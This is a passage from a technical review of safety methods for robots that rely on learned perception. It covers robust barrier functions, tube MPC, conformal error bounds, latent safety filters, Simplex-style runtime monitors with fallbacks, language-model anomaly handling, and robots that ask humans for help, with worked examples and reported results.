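| 10 m | 13.0 m/s | 0 m/s |

An error bound of 5 meters reduces the car's speed by 8% when an object is 40 meters away, but by 41% when it is 10 meters away. Camera-based distance errors usually shrink as an object gets closer, so using the same bound at all distances would make the car needlessly slow near objects. Dean and colleagues therefore let the bound $\varepsilon$ vary with the measurement.

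Unlike a car, which can always stop, a Segway falls over unless its wheels keep correcting its balance. For such a robot, there may be no command that satisfies the condition if the error bound is large enough. Dean and colleagues derive an error limit below which a suitable command always exists. Like Lindemann and colleagues, they also penalize violations in practice instead of forbidding them.

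In a test of the method, a simulated Segway estimated its position and tilt from camera images. With an ordinary barrier function, the estimation error reached 0.183, and the Segway left its safe range of tilt and tilt rate. With the robust version, which allowed for errors up to 0.2, it stayed within that range even though the error reached 0.201. The comparison used one run of each version, so it shows that the method can work but not how often.

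Culbertson (2023) notes in *Embracing Uncertainty* that Gaussian noise has no maximum size, so engineers can limit only the probability that the robot leaves the safe set within a fixed time.

### Tube MPC

A barrier function checks one command at a time, but model predictive control plans many steps ahead, and errors can accumulate over those steps. In tube MPC, the software plans a nominal trajectory and surrounds it with a tube that contains every state the errors could lead to. If $X$ is the set of safe states and $R_k$ is the set of possible deviations at step $k$, the planned state $z_k$ must satisfy

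$$z_k\in X\ominus R_k ,$$

which means that $z_k$ plus any deviation in $R_k$ is still in $X$.

The tube's width depends on how well the controller corrects deviations. Suppose each step adds an error of up to $w$, and feedback leaves a fraction $a$ of the previous deviation. The largest possible deviation after $k$ steps is then

$$r_k=w\,(1+a+a^2+\dots+a^{k-1}).$$

With $w$ = 0.1 meters and no correction ($a$ = 1), the deviation can reach 0.8 meters after 8 steps and 2 meters after 20. If feedback halves the deviation at each step, it never exceeds 0.2 meters. In a corridor with 0.8 meters of clearance on each side, the uncorrected tube fills the clearance after 8 steps, while the corrected tube always leaves at least 0.6 meters. Feedback cannot remove an error in the position estimate, because the controller steers by that estimate, so the tube must be wider to allow for that error.

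In *Pixels to Proofs*, Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to robots that plan directly from camera images. One network compresses each image into a short list of numbers, called a latent state, and a world model predicts how each action changes that state. Split conformal prediction bounds the world model's error at each step, and these bounds set the width of the tube. A classifier determines which latent states are unsafe.

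In simulation, a robot arm had to carry a cube without raising its gripper above 9 centimeters. Adding tubes to the planner raised the share of runs that obeyed this limit from 31% to 94%. When two arms moved a rope around an obstacle, tubes raised the share of safe runs from 69% to 100%, while the share that reached the goal fell from 92% to 89%, a difference of about one run. In a third task, the planner was safe in every run even without tubes.

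Planning with tubes took 0.36 to 0.65 seconds per step, which is too slow for the fastest layer of most robots. The physical robot in the study ran only the version without tubes. The main theorem guarantees only that the latent state stays in the tube with the chosen probability. The method relies on a classifier to judge whether everything in the tube is safe, and the classifier has its own error rate.

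### Error bounds for learned perception

For a learned perception model, the bound has to come from data. Dean and colleagues use an error model based on how many training examples lie close to the current state:

$$\text{error}\;\le\;L\gamma+\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n(x)}},$$

where $n(x)$ is the number of examples within a distance $\gamma$ of state $x$, $L$ describes how quickly the right answer changes between neighboring states, and $\sigma$ describes the noise in the training labels. With $L\gamma$ = 0.1 meters and $\sigma$ = 1 meter, 100 nearby examples give a bound of 0.2 meters, and 4 give 0.6. Engineers can use the formula to decide where to collect more images, namely in states where the controller tolerates little error.

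However, the formula counts similar states rather than similar images. If a hundred pictures were taken near one position in clear weather, the bound there is just as small in fog. The analysis rules out this problem by assuming that the robot's state fully determines the image.

Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Perceive With Confidence*, instead use conformal prediction to obtain a bound. Their four-legged robot walks through rooms full of chairs, and a pretrained network draws a 3D box around each chair. For each of 400 simulated rooms, the researchers computed a score, the smallest enlargement of the boxes that covers every visible chair from all 2,000 positions the planner might use. Because the score reflects the worst position in the room, the bound still holds if engineers change the planner and the robot takes different routes.

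The boxes had to grow by 0.73 meters on each side to have an 85% probability of covering all the visible chairs in a new room. Calibrating on the average over positions gave a margin of only 0.02 meters, but that margin limits the error rate per position, not per run. In tests in 30 physical rooms, the robot avoided collisions in 90% of the rooms with the larger margin and hit a chair in half of them with the smaller one. With only 30 rooms, the 90% result is consistent with a true rate from about 73% to 98%.

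The larger margin leaves less than half a meter of free space in a gap 1.8 meters wide. The robot recovered some room by combining views, treating a spot as free if an enlarged box from at least one position left it uncovered. This is valid because the guarantee covers all positions at once, as long as the chairs don't move.

### Safety filters in a learned world model

It is hard to write a barrier function for a hazard such as a toppling tower of blocks. A latent safety filter learns about such hazards from recordings of safe and failed attempts. A classifier gives each latent state $z$ a margin $\ell(z)$, which is negative for a failure. Using a world model's predictions, the filter then learns the value

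$$V(z)=\max_{\pi}\,\min_{t\ge 0}\,\ell(z_t),$$

which is the smallest future margin under the best possible policy $\pi$. If the proposed action would lead to a state whose value is close to zero or below, the filter replaces it with the action that best preserves safety.

The weakness is that a world model may predict a harmless result for an action it has no data about. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, give an example in which a simulated car drives into an obstacle that the training data didn't cover, and the model predicts that the car will suddenly reappear in a safe place. They therefore count high epistemic uncertainty as a failure too. An ensemble predicts the next latent state, its disagreement gives an uncertainty $u$, and the margin becomes

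$$\min\bigl\{\ell(z),\;\kappa(\tau-u)\bigr\},$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold and $\kappa$ a scaling constant. Since $V$ looks ahead, the filter can steer the robot away before it reaches an unfamiliar situation. Seo and colleagues set $\tau$ by conformal prediction on ordinary recordings, which limits false alarms but not missed dangers.

In simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The table shows the results from 1,000 starting positions.

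| What the filter counts as failure | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Known failures and high epistemic uncertainty | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| Known failures and high total uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

Using epistemic uncertainty cut failures by a third compared with the filter for known failures. Using total uncertainty, which includes randomness the robot cannot avoid, prevented few additional failures and left many more attempts unfinished. The researchers had a physical arm playing Jenga replay 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower. Fewer replays failed with the uncertainty-aware filter than the filter for known failures.

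Later work casts doubt on ensemble disagreement as the warning signal. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) tested a common type of world model on four simulated control tasks. When predictions started from unfamiliar states, disagreement was high at first but soon fell to its normal level, while the error in the predicted body positions kept growing. The predictions had drifted toward situations common in the training data, where the networks agreed. Seo and colleagues' filter has some protection against this, because $V$ keeps the worst margin along the whole prediction, including the early peak in disagreement. But Berger and colleagues also found growing errors in predictions from familiar states, where disagreement stayed low throughout.

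*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) shows how this can cause a collision. Cao and Bansal trained a world model on a simulated car, then added a slippery zone that made the car move 1.5 times as fast. The ensemble's disagreement hardly changed, and the car crashed when using Seo and colleagues' filter. Cao and Bansal's filter measures prediction error as the distance between the predicted latent state and the one computed from the next image. It uses recent errors to set a radius and judges an action by the lowest value of $V$ within that radius of the prediction. The error rose as soon as the car entered the slippery zone, and the filter steered the car away in time.

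Cao and Bansal also ran 480 trials on a physical arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a trash can. When the filters received images delayed by 10 time steps, their method prevented about twice as many failures as the best alternative. The mathematical guarantee is much weaker than these results. With the settings for the physical arm, it ensures that in at least 75% of runs, the error will exceed the radius in no more than 45% of time steps, plus an allowance that shrinks as runs get longer. The method also needs to observe an error before it can respond, so it cannot prevent an accident caused by the first unexpected error.

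### The cost of a bound that holds

If a bound is too small, a controller can follow its rules exactly and still cause a crash. Suppose the car with a 5-meter bound has a wet camera lens that makes every distance appear 12 meters too long. When the car reaches the truck, the measured distance is still 12 meters, so the filter permits 4.7 meters per second. A bound of 12 meters would prevent this. At a measured 40 meters, it would lower the permitted speed only from 14.4 to 12.5 meters per second. But with an accurate camera, the car would have to stop 12 meters short of every object, so it could not park or keep its place in a line of traffic. Engineers can keep the smaller bound if they have another way to detect errors that exceed it, and a fallback to switch to.

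Even the larger bound wouldn't help if the detector missed the truck, because the filter would have no distance to correct. Dixit and colleagues' calibration does count missed chairs, since the enlarged boxes must cover them. But a single missed chair can require a large margin around all the others, and the detector may still miss a type of object that never appeared in the calibration rooms.

In their simulations, the robot also reached its goal less often when the margin was wider. They divided 400 rooms between improving the detector and calibrating it. An even split gave a margin of 0.64 meters, and the robot reached its goal in 94% of test rooms. With 100 rooms for calibration, the margin grew to 0.93 meters and the robot reached its goal in 76%. It had no collisions in either case, so the wider margin brought no measurable safety benefit.

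*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) directly measures the drawbacks of stricter limits. In its simulation, a planner steers a ball through a maze with walls and one movable block, and a filter brakes the ball when an action looks dangerous. Conformal prediction sets the filter's threshold to limit the share of dangerous actions it accepts. One version of the filter uses the world model's latent state, and another uses a separate network trained only to recognize danger.

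| Dangerous actions the filter may accept | Safe actions refused, world model's latent state | Safe actions refused, separate network |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 4% |
| 2% | 30% | 16% |
| 0.2% | 67% | 28% |

At the 2% setting, the first version accepted 1.8% of all dangerous actions, as intended, but 15% of those made dangerous by the block. The block was visible in the images, but the world model's latent state contained almost no information about it. The overall rate stayed low because the walls caused most of the danger. The separate network reduced the rate for the block to 3%.

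The difference was just as clear when the filters ran with the planner. Without a filter, the ball reached 72% of the reachable goals, but 48% of all runs ended in a collision. With the world model's latent state, collisions fell to 4% of runs, but the ball reached only 39% of reachable goals. With the separate network, the ball reached 72% of reachable goals, the same as without a filter, and 7% of runs ended in a collision. Much of the drop in goals reached under a strict limit in this maze therefore came from missing information about the block, which a wider safety margin could not supply.

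## Monitors that switch the robot to a fallback

A controller that allows for 5 meters of measurement error is safe only while the error stays below 5 meters. A runtime monitor checks for signs that the error has grown larger, and its alarm switches the robot to a fallback such as stopping or landing. This prevents an accident only if the alarm comes in time and the robot can still carry out the fallback from where it is. Aerospace engineers worked on both problems long before robots relied on neural networks.

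### The Simplex architecture

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the basic idea with a program that sorts lists. Suppose engineers have a fast sorting program that is too complex to verify and a slow one they have proved correct. They let the fast program rearrange the items but not change, add or delete any, then check in a single pass that the result is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead. The final list is always correct, however unreliable the fast program is.

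The Simplex architecture applies this idea to machines. An advanced controller normally runs the machine, a simple trusted controller stands by, and a decision module switches between them. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), the architecture was originally meant to let engineers test and update complex controllers on safety-critical systems. A control command, unlike a sorted list, often can't be checked quickly for correctness, so the decision module makes the easier check of whether the trusted controller could still keep the machine safe after the command. If so, the command goes ahead, even if it is a poor one.

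For example, suppose a drone is flying toward a wall at 10 meters per second, and its trusted controller can brake at 5 meters per second squared. Braking takes 10 meters. The module checks ten times a second, so the drone covers another meter between checks, and the measured distance may be 2 meters too long. The module therefore has to switch at a measured distance of 13 meters. If it switches later, the drone may not stop in time.

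Sha's example of a production system is the Boeing 777, which has two flight controllers. The normal controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft. The secondary controller is simpler and uses control laws from the older Boeing 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the secondary one can handle.

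Engineers disagree about how much they have to prove about the backup controller. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one approach that puts most of the verification work into the backup and the switching logic, and another that assumes nothing about the backup. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) takes the second approach. Its system checks the backup's safety during operation, so engineers don't have to prove it beforehand and can use a neural network as the backup. In a case study with groups of F-16 aircraft, the system provably prevented collisions even though the neural networks sometimes issued unsafe commands.

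The module can also return control to the advanced controller. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), it does so once the system is safe and stable. If the drone switched in both directions at 13 meters, a small measurement error could make it alternate rapidly between controllers. Requiring 20 meters of clearance before switching back would prevent most of this rapid switching.

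*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still builds on the design, using it to limit a learned controller's authority because completely verifying such a controller is infeasible.

### The aircraft standard

Aviation has an industry standard for this architecture, ASTM F3269. Its current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), presents "run-time assurance" as an alternative to showing at design time that a function is safe. This could let manufacturers use components they cannot certify by traditional methods, such as machine-learning software or parts from the car industry. The committee wrote the standard with uncrewed aircraft in mind, though it may also apply to crewed ones.

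Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who are members of the working group, describe a draft of that edition in *ASTM F3269*. The unproven part, called the "complex function", is surrounded by an input manager that checks incoming data, a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions. These surrounding parts need the level of assurance that the complex function would need without them. For example, if an error in the autopilot could destroy the aircraft, the monitor and recovery function must meet the strictest level.

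The other main requirement is coverage, which means that at every operating point of the complex function, a monitor can detect misbehavior and a recovery function can keep the aircraft safe. A delivery drone whose only recovery function is to land would not have coverage over a lake. Its designers would have to add another recovery function, such as flying back to shore, or forbid flights over the lake.

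The standard's examples differ in what they protect. One is a ground-collision avoidance system that works separately from whatever is flying the aircraft. Its automatic version, Auto GCAS, recovers with a predefined roll and pull-up. Another is a machine-learning autopilot backed up first by a recovery function and then by the pilot. In a third, from the German Aerospace Center, a monitor ends a cargo drone's flight if the drone leaves its permitted area, mainly to protect people on the ground.

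All of these monitors need trustworthy data. A drone can measure its own altitude and position with well-understood sensors, but it may depend on a neural network to find wires and trees. If the network fails, the drone has no trusted measurement of the obstacles, and a backup controller that needs one will fail too.

### Recovery sets

Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, designed a fallback for when learned perception fails. They assume that some simpler measurements $y$, such as speed and orientation, stay accurate after the failure. These measurements are not enough to continue the mission, but in some states they may be enough to keep the robot safe.

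A recovery set $X_R$ is a set of such states. Let $\pi_R$ be a policy that chooses actions from $y$ alone, and let $f(x,u,w)$ be the state that follows from state $x$, action $u$ and disturbance $w$, such as wind. Then $X_R$ contains only safe states and satisfies

$$f(x,\pi_R(y),w)\in X_R\quad\text{for every }x\in X_R\text{ and every possible }w .$$

Once the robot is in the set, it can stay there without the failed component. A drone standing still in a field is in the set because it doesn't need to detect obstacles there, but a drone standing on a busy road is not.

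Rules for automated road vehicles use a related term, "minimal risk condition", for a stable stopped state. A car parked on the shoulder may also be in a recovery set. A car stopped in a traffic lane or on a railroad crossing is in a stable stopped state too, but staying there isn't safe. The stopping maneuver can also cause harm, as when a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian while pulling over in 2023.

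### Two plans with the same first action

Having a field nearby is of no use if the drone is moving too fast to reach it blind. Fallback-Safe MPC therefore changes the robot's normal behavior so that a recovery set always stays within reach. At each time step, it computes a nominal plan for the mission and a fallback plan that uses only the trusted measurements. With $u_0$ and $u_0^F$ as the first actions of the two plans, it solves

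$$\min\;C\quad\text{subject to}\quad R_k\subseteq X\;\;(k=0,\dots,T),\qquad R_{T+1}\subseteq X_R,\qquad u_0=u_0^F .$$

Here $C$ is the cost of the nominal plan, $X$ is the set of safe states, and $R_k$ is step $k$ of a tube around the fallback plan, as in tube MPC. The tube allows for any disturbance and any perception error within a chosen bound, so the fallback must be safe at every step and end in the recovery set even if the perception estimate was wrong by the full bound.

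The robot then repeats the following procedure:

1. It reads the perception estimate, the trusted measurements and an anomaly score.
2. If the score doesn't trigger an alarm, it computes both plans, carries out their shared first action and stores the rest of the fallback plan.
3. If the score does trigger an alarm, it ignores the new estimate and follows the stored fallback plan.
4. When that plan ends, the recovery policy keeps the robot in the recovery set.

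The shared first action makes the switch possible. When an alarm sounds, the robot has already taken the first step of a complete fallback plan computed before the alarm. If no alarm sounds, the rest of that plan, followed by one step of the recovery policy, is still a valid fallback from the new state. So a robot that starts with a fallback will have one at every later step, as long as perception errors stay within the bound until the alarm.

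Sinha and colleagues tested the planner on a simulated drone with a perfect monitor, which isolates the effect of the planning. In one test, the drone had to cross a road on which it could not safely land. It first slowed down and kept the near side within reach, then crossed once it found a path from which it could land on the far side. With a second planner, which searched for a fallback only after the camera system failed, the drone came down on the road. In another test, the drone's vision failed during a landing. The drone climbed into open air, a maneuver that needs no position estimate, while a drone using a planner that assumed working perception crashed.

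A smaller error bound lets the drone fly less cautiously, but perception exceeds it more often, so the drone has to abandon more missions.

### Calibrating the alarm on each run's first fault

No real monitor is perfect, so engineers must set a threshold for the anomaly score. Split conformal prediction can do this, but successive images from one flight violate its assumption that the data are exchangeable. Sinha and colleagues avoid the problem by using at most one example per run. The robot is safe if the alarm comes no later than the first fault, which is the first time step at which the perception error exceeds the bound. The guarantee does not depend on the scores after that step.

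They therefore record complete runs with known true positions, find the first fault in each, and keep only the anomaly score from that moment. Runs without a fault contribute no score. If the runs are independent, these scores are too.

Suppose 39 recorded runs contain a fault. If the alarm threshold is set at the third-lowest of their scores, the usual rank argument gives a probability of 3/40 = 7.5% that the alarm misses the first fault of a new run. Any alarm earlier in the run can only lower the miss rate.

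For a setting $\delta$ and $n$ recorded faults, the paper proves that

$$\Pr(\text{safe for the whole run})\;\ge\;1-\delta-\frac{1}{n+1}-\mathrm{TV}(P,P').$$

In the example, $\delta$ is 7.5% and the next term is 2.5%, so the robot stays safe with probability at least 90% if the last term is zero. That term is the total variation distance between $P$, the distribution of first faults during calibration, and $P'$, their distribution during deployment. It is the largest difference between any event's probability under $P$ and its probability under $P'$.

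This distance can be large even when the change seems modest. If rain caused 70% of the recorded faults and snow 30%, but each causes half of the faults in deployment, the distance can be 0.2, which lowers the guaranteed probability of safety from 90% to 70%. A cause that never appeared in calibration could make the guarantee useless, and engineers usually can't measure the distance in advance.

The distance is zero if the mix of conditions stays the same and engineers collect the data by running the planner they will later deploy, with a supervisor that has access to the true position and triggers the fallback at the first fault. This solves a common problem with conformal methods, that a new planner changes the data. It also keeps the robot safe while it collects examples of failures. But the supervisor needs accurate positions from another source, which may be hard to obtain outside a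 test site.

### The taxiing test

Sinha and colleagues tested the complete method in X-Plane 11, a realistic flight simulator. An aircraft had to taxi along a runway without straying more than 6 meters from the center line. A neural network estimated its position and heading from camera images. The researchers had trained the network on 40,000 images from clear mornings, but the test runs included rain, snow and darkness. In 20 demonstration runs without a monitor, rain began after 20 seconds and the aircraft left the runway every time.

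The monitor used the reconstruction error of an autoencoder trained on the same clear-weather images. A fault was a position error of more than 1.3 meters or a heading error of more than 7 degrees, and the fallback was to brake to a stop. The researchers calibrated the monitor on 100 runs and evaluated it on 900 others with the same mix of conditions.

The miss rate stayed within the proven bound at every setting. The fallback almost never triggered without a fault for risk tolerances as low as 5%. With a tolerance of 10%, no aircraft left the runway. In over 80% of the runs that triggered the fallback, the aircraft would have failed if it had continued.

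This is good evidence that a simple anomaly score can prevent accidents when the calibration conditions match the test conditions. But the monitor isn't the only reason there were no accidents, since an aircraft near the center line can have an undetected error of 1.5 meters and still be far from the edge. The paper also doesn't state how many of the 900 runs used the 10% setting, so we can't calculate a precise upper limit on the accident rate.

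Up to a fifth of the stops were unnecessary, even though the false-alarm rate was near zero. In those runs, perception had exceeded its error bound, but the aircraft would have stayed on the runway anyway. Sinha and colleagues suggest tuning future monitors to detect only the perception faults that lead to accidents.

They also emphasize that the method needed far fewer samples than training the network did. That comparison is generous to the method, because it counts the method's samples in runs and the network's in images, and each run contains many images for which the true position must be known. The simulation also treats a stopped aircraft as safe, but on an active runway, other aircraft would have to know it was there.

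### Rare risks

The guarantee is much harder to obtain for rare failures. To keep the total risk at a tolerance $\delta$, the monitor must reserve $1/(n+1)$ of it for the limited number of recorded faults. Something is left over only if

$$n\;>\;\frac{1}{\delta}-1 .$$

A tolerance of 10% requires at least 10 recorded faults, 1% requires at least 100, and one in a million requires at least a million. With fewer faults, only a monitor that always raises an alarm satisfies the guarantee.

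The formula overstates the difficulty in one respect, because it treats every run as if it had a fault. An accident requires both a fault and a missed alarm. If faults occur on 1 flight in 1,000 and the monitor misses 1 fault in 1,000, the accident rate is at most one in a million flights. Establishing that miss rate requires only 1,000 recorded faults, but at one fault per 1,000 flights, recording them still takes about a million flights.

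Engineers need fewer flights if they provoke faults, for example by flying in heavy rain. But staged faults may differ from those that occur in service, in which case the total variation term is no longer zero. The method is therefore best suited to moderate risks in conditions that engineers can anticipate and reproduce. For example, Sinha and colleagues suggest running calibration trials before an aircraft trained on American runways starts operating in Europe.

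### Returning to the mission

Fallback-Safe MPC cannot return to normal operation after an alarm. Its calibration covers only the first fault of a run, so it provides no rule for deciding when perception has recovered. If glare triggers an alarm for half a second, a delivery drone lands without completing its trip.

A fallback can be less drastic. *Making Embodied AI Reliable* (Zheng, Weerakoon and colleagues, 2026) lists several options, including reduced autonomy, a restricted operating area and a request for human help, but it is a research agenda and reports no tests of them. Nagarajan and colleagues also allow for several recovery functions in one aircraft, with a monitor that selects among them. To choose well, the software has to identify the type of problem, but an anomaly score contains almost no information about that.

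### Language models that choose a fallback

Some hazards don't show up as perception faults. A drone may correctly locate its landing pad on a building and still have to land elsewhere because the building is on fire. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) presents AESOP, a method that uses a language model to recognize such situations. AESOP has two stages because the language model is too slow to check every image.

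In the first stage, an object detector lists what the camera sees, and a small language model turns the description into a vector $e$, called an embedding. Similar descriptions have similar embeddings. In its simplest form, the anomaly score compares $e$ with the embeddings $e_i$ from earlier normal operation:

$$s(e)=-\max_i\frac{e_i^{\top}e}{\lVert e_i\rVert\,\lVert e\rVert}.$$

The score is low if the robot has seen something similar before. The alarm threshold is set so that about 5% of normal observations exceed it. At ten observations a second, that could cause up to 1,800 alarms an hour, so the second stage must be able to dismiss harmless ones.

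An alarm sends the scene description to a large language model, which either lets the mission continue or picks one of several fallbacks. To keep every fallback possible in the meantime, the planner prepares one plan for each recovery set and requires these plans to share their first $K$ steps, where $K$ is the longest time the model may take to respond. The drone follows the shared steps while it waits, and these steps usually slow it down. If the model classifies the anomaly as harmless, the drone resumes its mission.

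In 500 simulated scenarios, with 1.5 seconds allowed for the model's answer, the planner always got the drone to the recovery set that the model had chosen. Fallback-Safe MPC, which makes no allowance for the delay, did so in 23% of scenarios, and a planner that looked for a fallback only after the alarm did so in 15%. The drones that missed the chosen set didn't necessarily crash. Fallback-Safe MPC keeps at least one recovery set within reach, though it may not be the one that the model prefers.

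The 1.5 seconds was also optimistic. On the drone's own hardware, with queries sent over a network, GPT-3.5 took 3.1 seconds on average and GPT-4 took 18.9. At the simulated drone's average speed of 2.5 meters per second, it would cover about 4 meters in 1.5 seconds but 47 meters in 18.9. A drone can wait for the answer if it has a safe place to hover, but a car on a highway can't safely stop to wait.

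Faster models made more mistakes. In written scenarios about an air taxi, GPT-4 recognized 89% of the dangerous anomalies and wrongly intervened in 10% of the harmless ones. GPT-3.5 recognized 82% and wrongly intervened in 28%. The first stage had a similar trade-off in simulated driving scenes. A small embedding model that took 0.03 seconds caught 69% of the anomalies, while a larger one that took 0.32 seconds caught 95%, both at a 5% false alarm rate. These tests gave the embedding models perfect lists of objects, so real detection errors would make the results worse.

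Newer language models outperform these, so the accuracy figures are dated. Even with newer models, though, the drone avoids a hazard only if both stages recognize it. If the first stage catches 95% of hazards and the second catches 89% of those, together they catch about 85%. AESOP guarantees mathematically that the drone can reach whichever recovery set the model picks, but not that the model picks the right one.

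Sinha and colleagues demonstrated three cases on a physical drone. The drone landed normally among familiar clutter. It diverted to a second landing pad when another drone occupied the first, or to a holding area if both were occupied. An unfamiliar keyboard on the ground triggered the first stage's alarm, but the language model correctly let the drone land.

### Preparing the fallback before the alarm

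Engineers have to define AESOP's recovery sets by hand, which is impractical in a city where roofs and parking lots may be occupied. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) introduces FORTRESS, which uses models to find these sets. It does the slow reasoning during normal flight and stores the results. A vision-language model marks possible landing sites, such as empty flat roofs, in the camera image. Another model lists general types of danger, such as "near human" or "high temperature".

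For each type of danger $\phi$, the software measures how far the embeddings of known safe scenes are from the embedding of $\phi$. It then sets a threshold $\Delta_\phi$ that nearly all of these distances exceed. If $D_\phi(x)$ is the distance for the objects near location $x$, the location counts as unsafe when

$$\theta_\phi(x)=\Delta_\phi-D_\phi(x)>0 .$$

After an alarm, the planner looks for a path to a stored landing site, keeping the largest $\theta_\phi$ along the path as low as possible. Physical obstacles count as another type of danger. If the planner finds no safe path, it tries another site.

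The table compares the average times that the two methods took on drone hardware.

| Method | Task | When it runs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AESOP | Detecting objects | Continuously | 0.025 s |
| AESOP | Computing the embedding | Continuously | 0.028–0.32 s |
| AESOP | Choosing a response | After the alarm | 3.1–18.9 s |
| FORTRESS | Finding landing sites | Before the alarm | 5.8 s |
| FORTRESS | Listing types of danger | Before the alarm | 3.7–15.7 s |
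| FORTRESS | Calibrating thresholds | Before the alarm | 3.9–5.4 s |
| FORTRESS | Checking for danger | After the alarm | 0.011 s |
| FORTRESS | Planning a path | After the alarm | 1.28 s |

In a simulated city, FORTRESS produced safe plans for landing on roofs more than 90% of the time. Ganai and colleagues compared it with two methods adapted from earlier work, giving all three the same landing sites and path planner. The method based on AESOP's fallback planner avoided collisions but flew into other dangers, such as a rooftop party. The other kept 4 meters away from every object, even harmless ones, and often found no path.

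The check for danger was less consistent than the planning results suggest. Ganai and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of dangerous scenes caught and the share of safe scenes accepted. A different embedding model was best on each dataset, scoring 0.97 on written scenes for boats, 0.90 on written scenes for cars and 0.90 on data from a four-legged robot at a construction site. On the robot's data, the other two models scored only 0.73 and 0.66, and even the best one missed 18% of the dangerous scenes. Engineers would have to choose a model before knowing which one suited the site.

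Asking a reasoning model directly about each scene gave a balanced accuracy of up to 0.87 on the robot's data, so the main advantage of preparing in advance is speed. The calibration data contain no dangerous scenes, so the thresholds limit false alarms but not missed dangers.

FORTRESS also lacks the central guarantee of Fallback-Safe MPC, that the robot can reach a recovery set at every step. It plans a path only after the alarm, and in the simulation it found no safe plan when every roof had something dangerous on it. A planner with that guarantee would have slowed down or changed course before the last free roof was out of reach. The stored landing sites could serve as recovery sets, but the drone would need to keep checking that they were still empty.

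## Asking a human when the robot is unsure

A fallback such as landing or stopping can keep a robot safe, but it interrupts the task. A person could often resolve the problem in a few seconds, for example by telling the robot which of two objects to pick up. But people's time is limited, so designers want the robot to ask only when an answer is likely to prevent a mistake.

### From scores to a question

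Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, developed such a rule, called KnowNo, for robots that use a language model to plan. Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and the counter has both a metal bowl and a plastic one. KnowNo then works as follows:

1. The language model writes four possible next actions, labeled A to D, and the software adds option E, "an option not listed here".
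2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and the software reads the probability of each letter.
3. The software keeps every option whose probability reaches a threshold.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

The letters matter because each extra word lowers the probability of a sentence, so a comparison of whole sentences would favor short actions.

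The threshold comes from split conformal prediction. For each calibration scenario, the score is one minus the probability that the model gave to the right option. With 99 scenarios and a 15% error rate, the software uses the 85th smallest score. If that score is 0.80, it keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.20. The model's probabilities for two instructions might be:

| Option | "Put the bowl in the microwave" | "Put the plastic bowl in the microwave" |
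|---|---|---|
| Metal bowl in the microwave | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Plastic bowl in the microwave | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| Both bowls in the microwave | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| A bowl in the sink | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| An option not listed here | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Two options remain for the first instruction, so the robot asks. If it had taken the most probable option, it would have put metal in the microwave. For the second instruction, only the plastic bowl remains, so the robot acts. Lowering the error rate to 5% means using the 95th smallest score. If that score is 0.96, the threshold drops to 0.04, and the robot also asks about the second instruction, even though it is clear.

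For tasks with several steps, the software scores each calibration run by the lowest probability the model gave to a correct action at any step. One threshold then applies to the whole run.

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on physical robots. In an office kitchen, a mobile robot followed single instructions, with a target of 85% correct plans. In a sorting task with several steps, an arm arranged toy food according to a simulated person's preferences, with a target of 75%. They compared KnowNo with a rule that adds options, starting with the most probable, until their total probability reaches a set level. They tuned that level to give the same share of correct plans as KnowNo.

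| Task | Rule | Correct plans | Completed tasks | How often the robot asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen | Comparison rule | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Kitchen | Never asks | 62% | 51% | Never |
| Sorting | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Sorting | Comparison rule | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Sorting | Never asks | 41% | 38% | Never |

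Asking clearly helped, but the robot had to ask often. In the kitchen, it asked in 67% of tasks, which raised the share of correct plans by 25 percentage points, so only about 25 of every 67 questions changed the outcome. In the sorting task, the robot needed help at least once in 92% of runs. With this method, a worse model takes up more of people's time instead of causing more mistakes. With GPT-3.5, whose answers were biased toward certain letters, the share of correct plans stayed at 87%, but the robot would have asked in 86% of tasks.

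The kitchen robot completed only 76% of its tasks because the guarantee covers the choice of action, not whether the robot can carry it out. The guarantee also assumes that the text given to the model describes the scene correctly. If the object detector misses the metal bowl, the model may not detect the ambiguity, and the robot would then not ask for help.

The error rate also counts harmless and harmful failures together. If several options remain but none is right, the person can stop the robot. If the only remaining option is wrong, the robot acts without asking, and the guarantee sets no separate limit on such mistakes.

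### Reducing needless questions

Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, reduced the number of questions by training the language model with the threshold in mind. Let $p_y$ be the probability of the right action, $p_{\max}$ the highest probability of any wrong action, and $\delta$ the threshold. To the usual training loss they add a multiple of

$$\mathbf 1(p_y\ge\delta)\,\max(p_{\max}-\delta,\,0).$$

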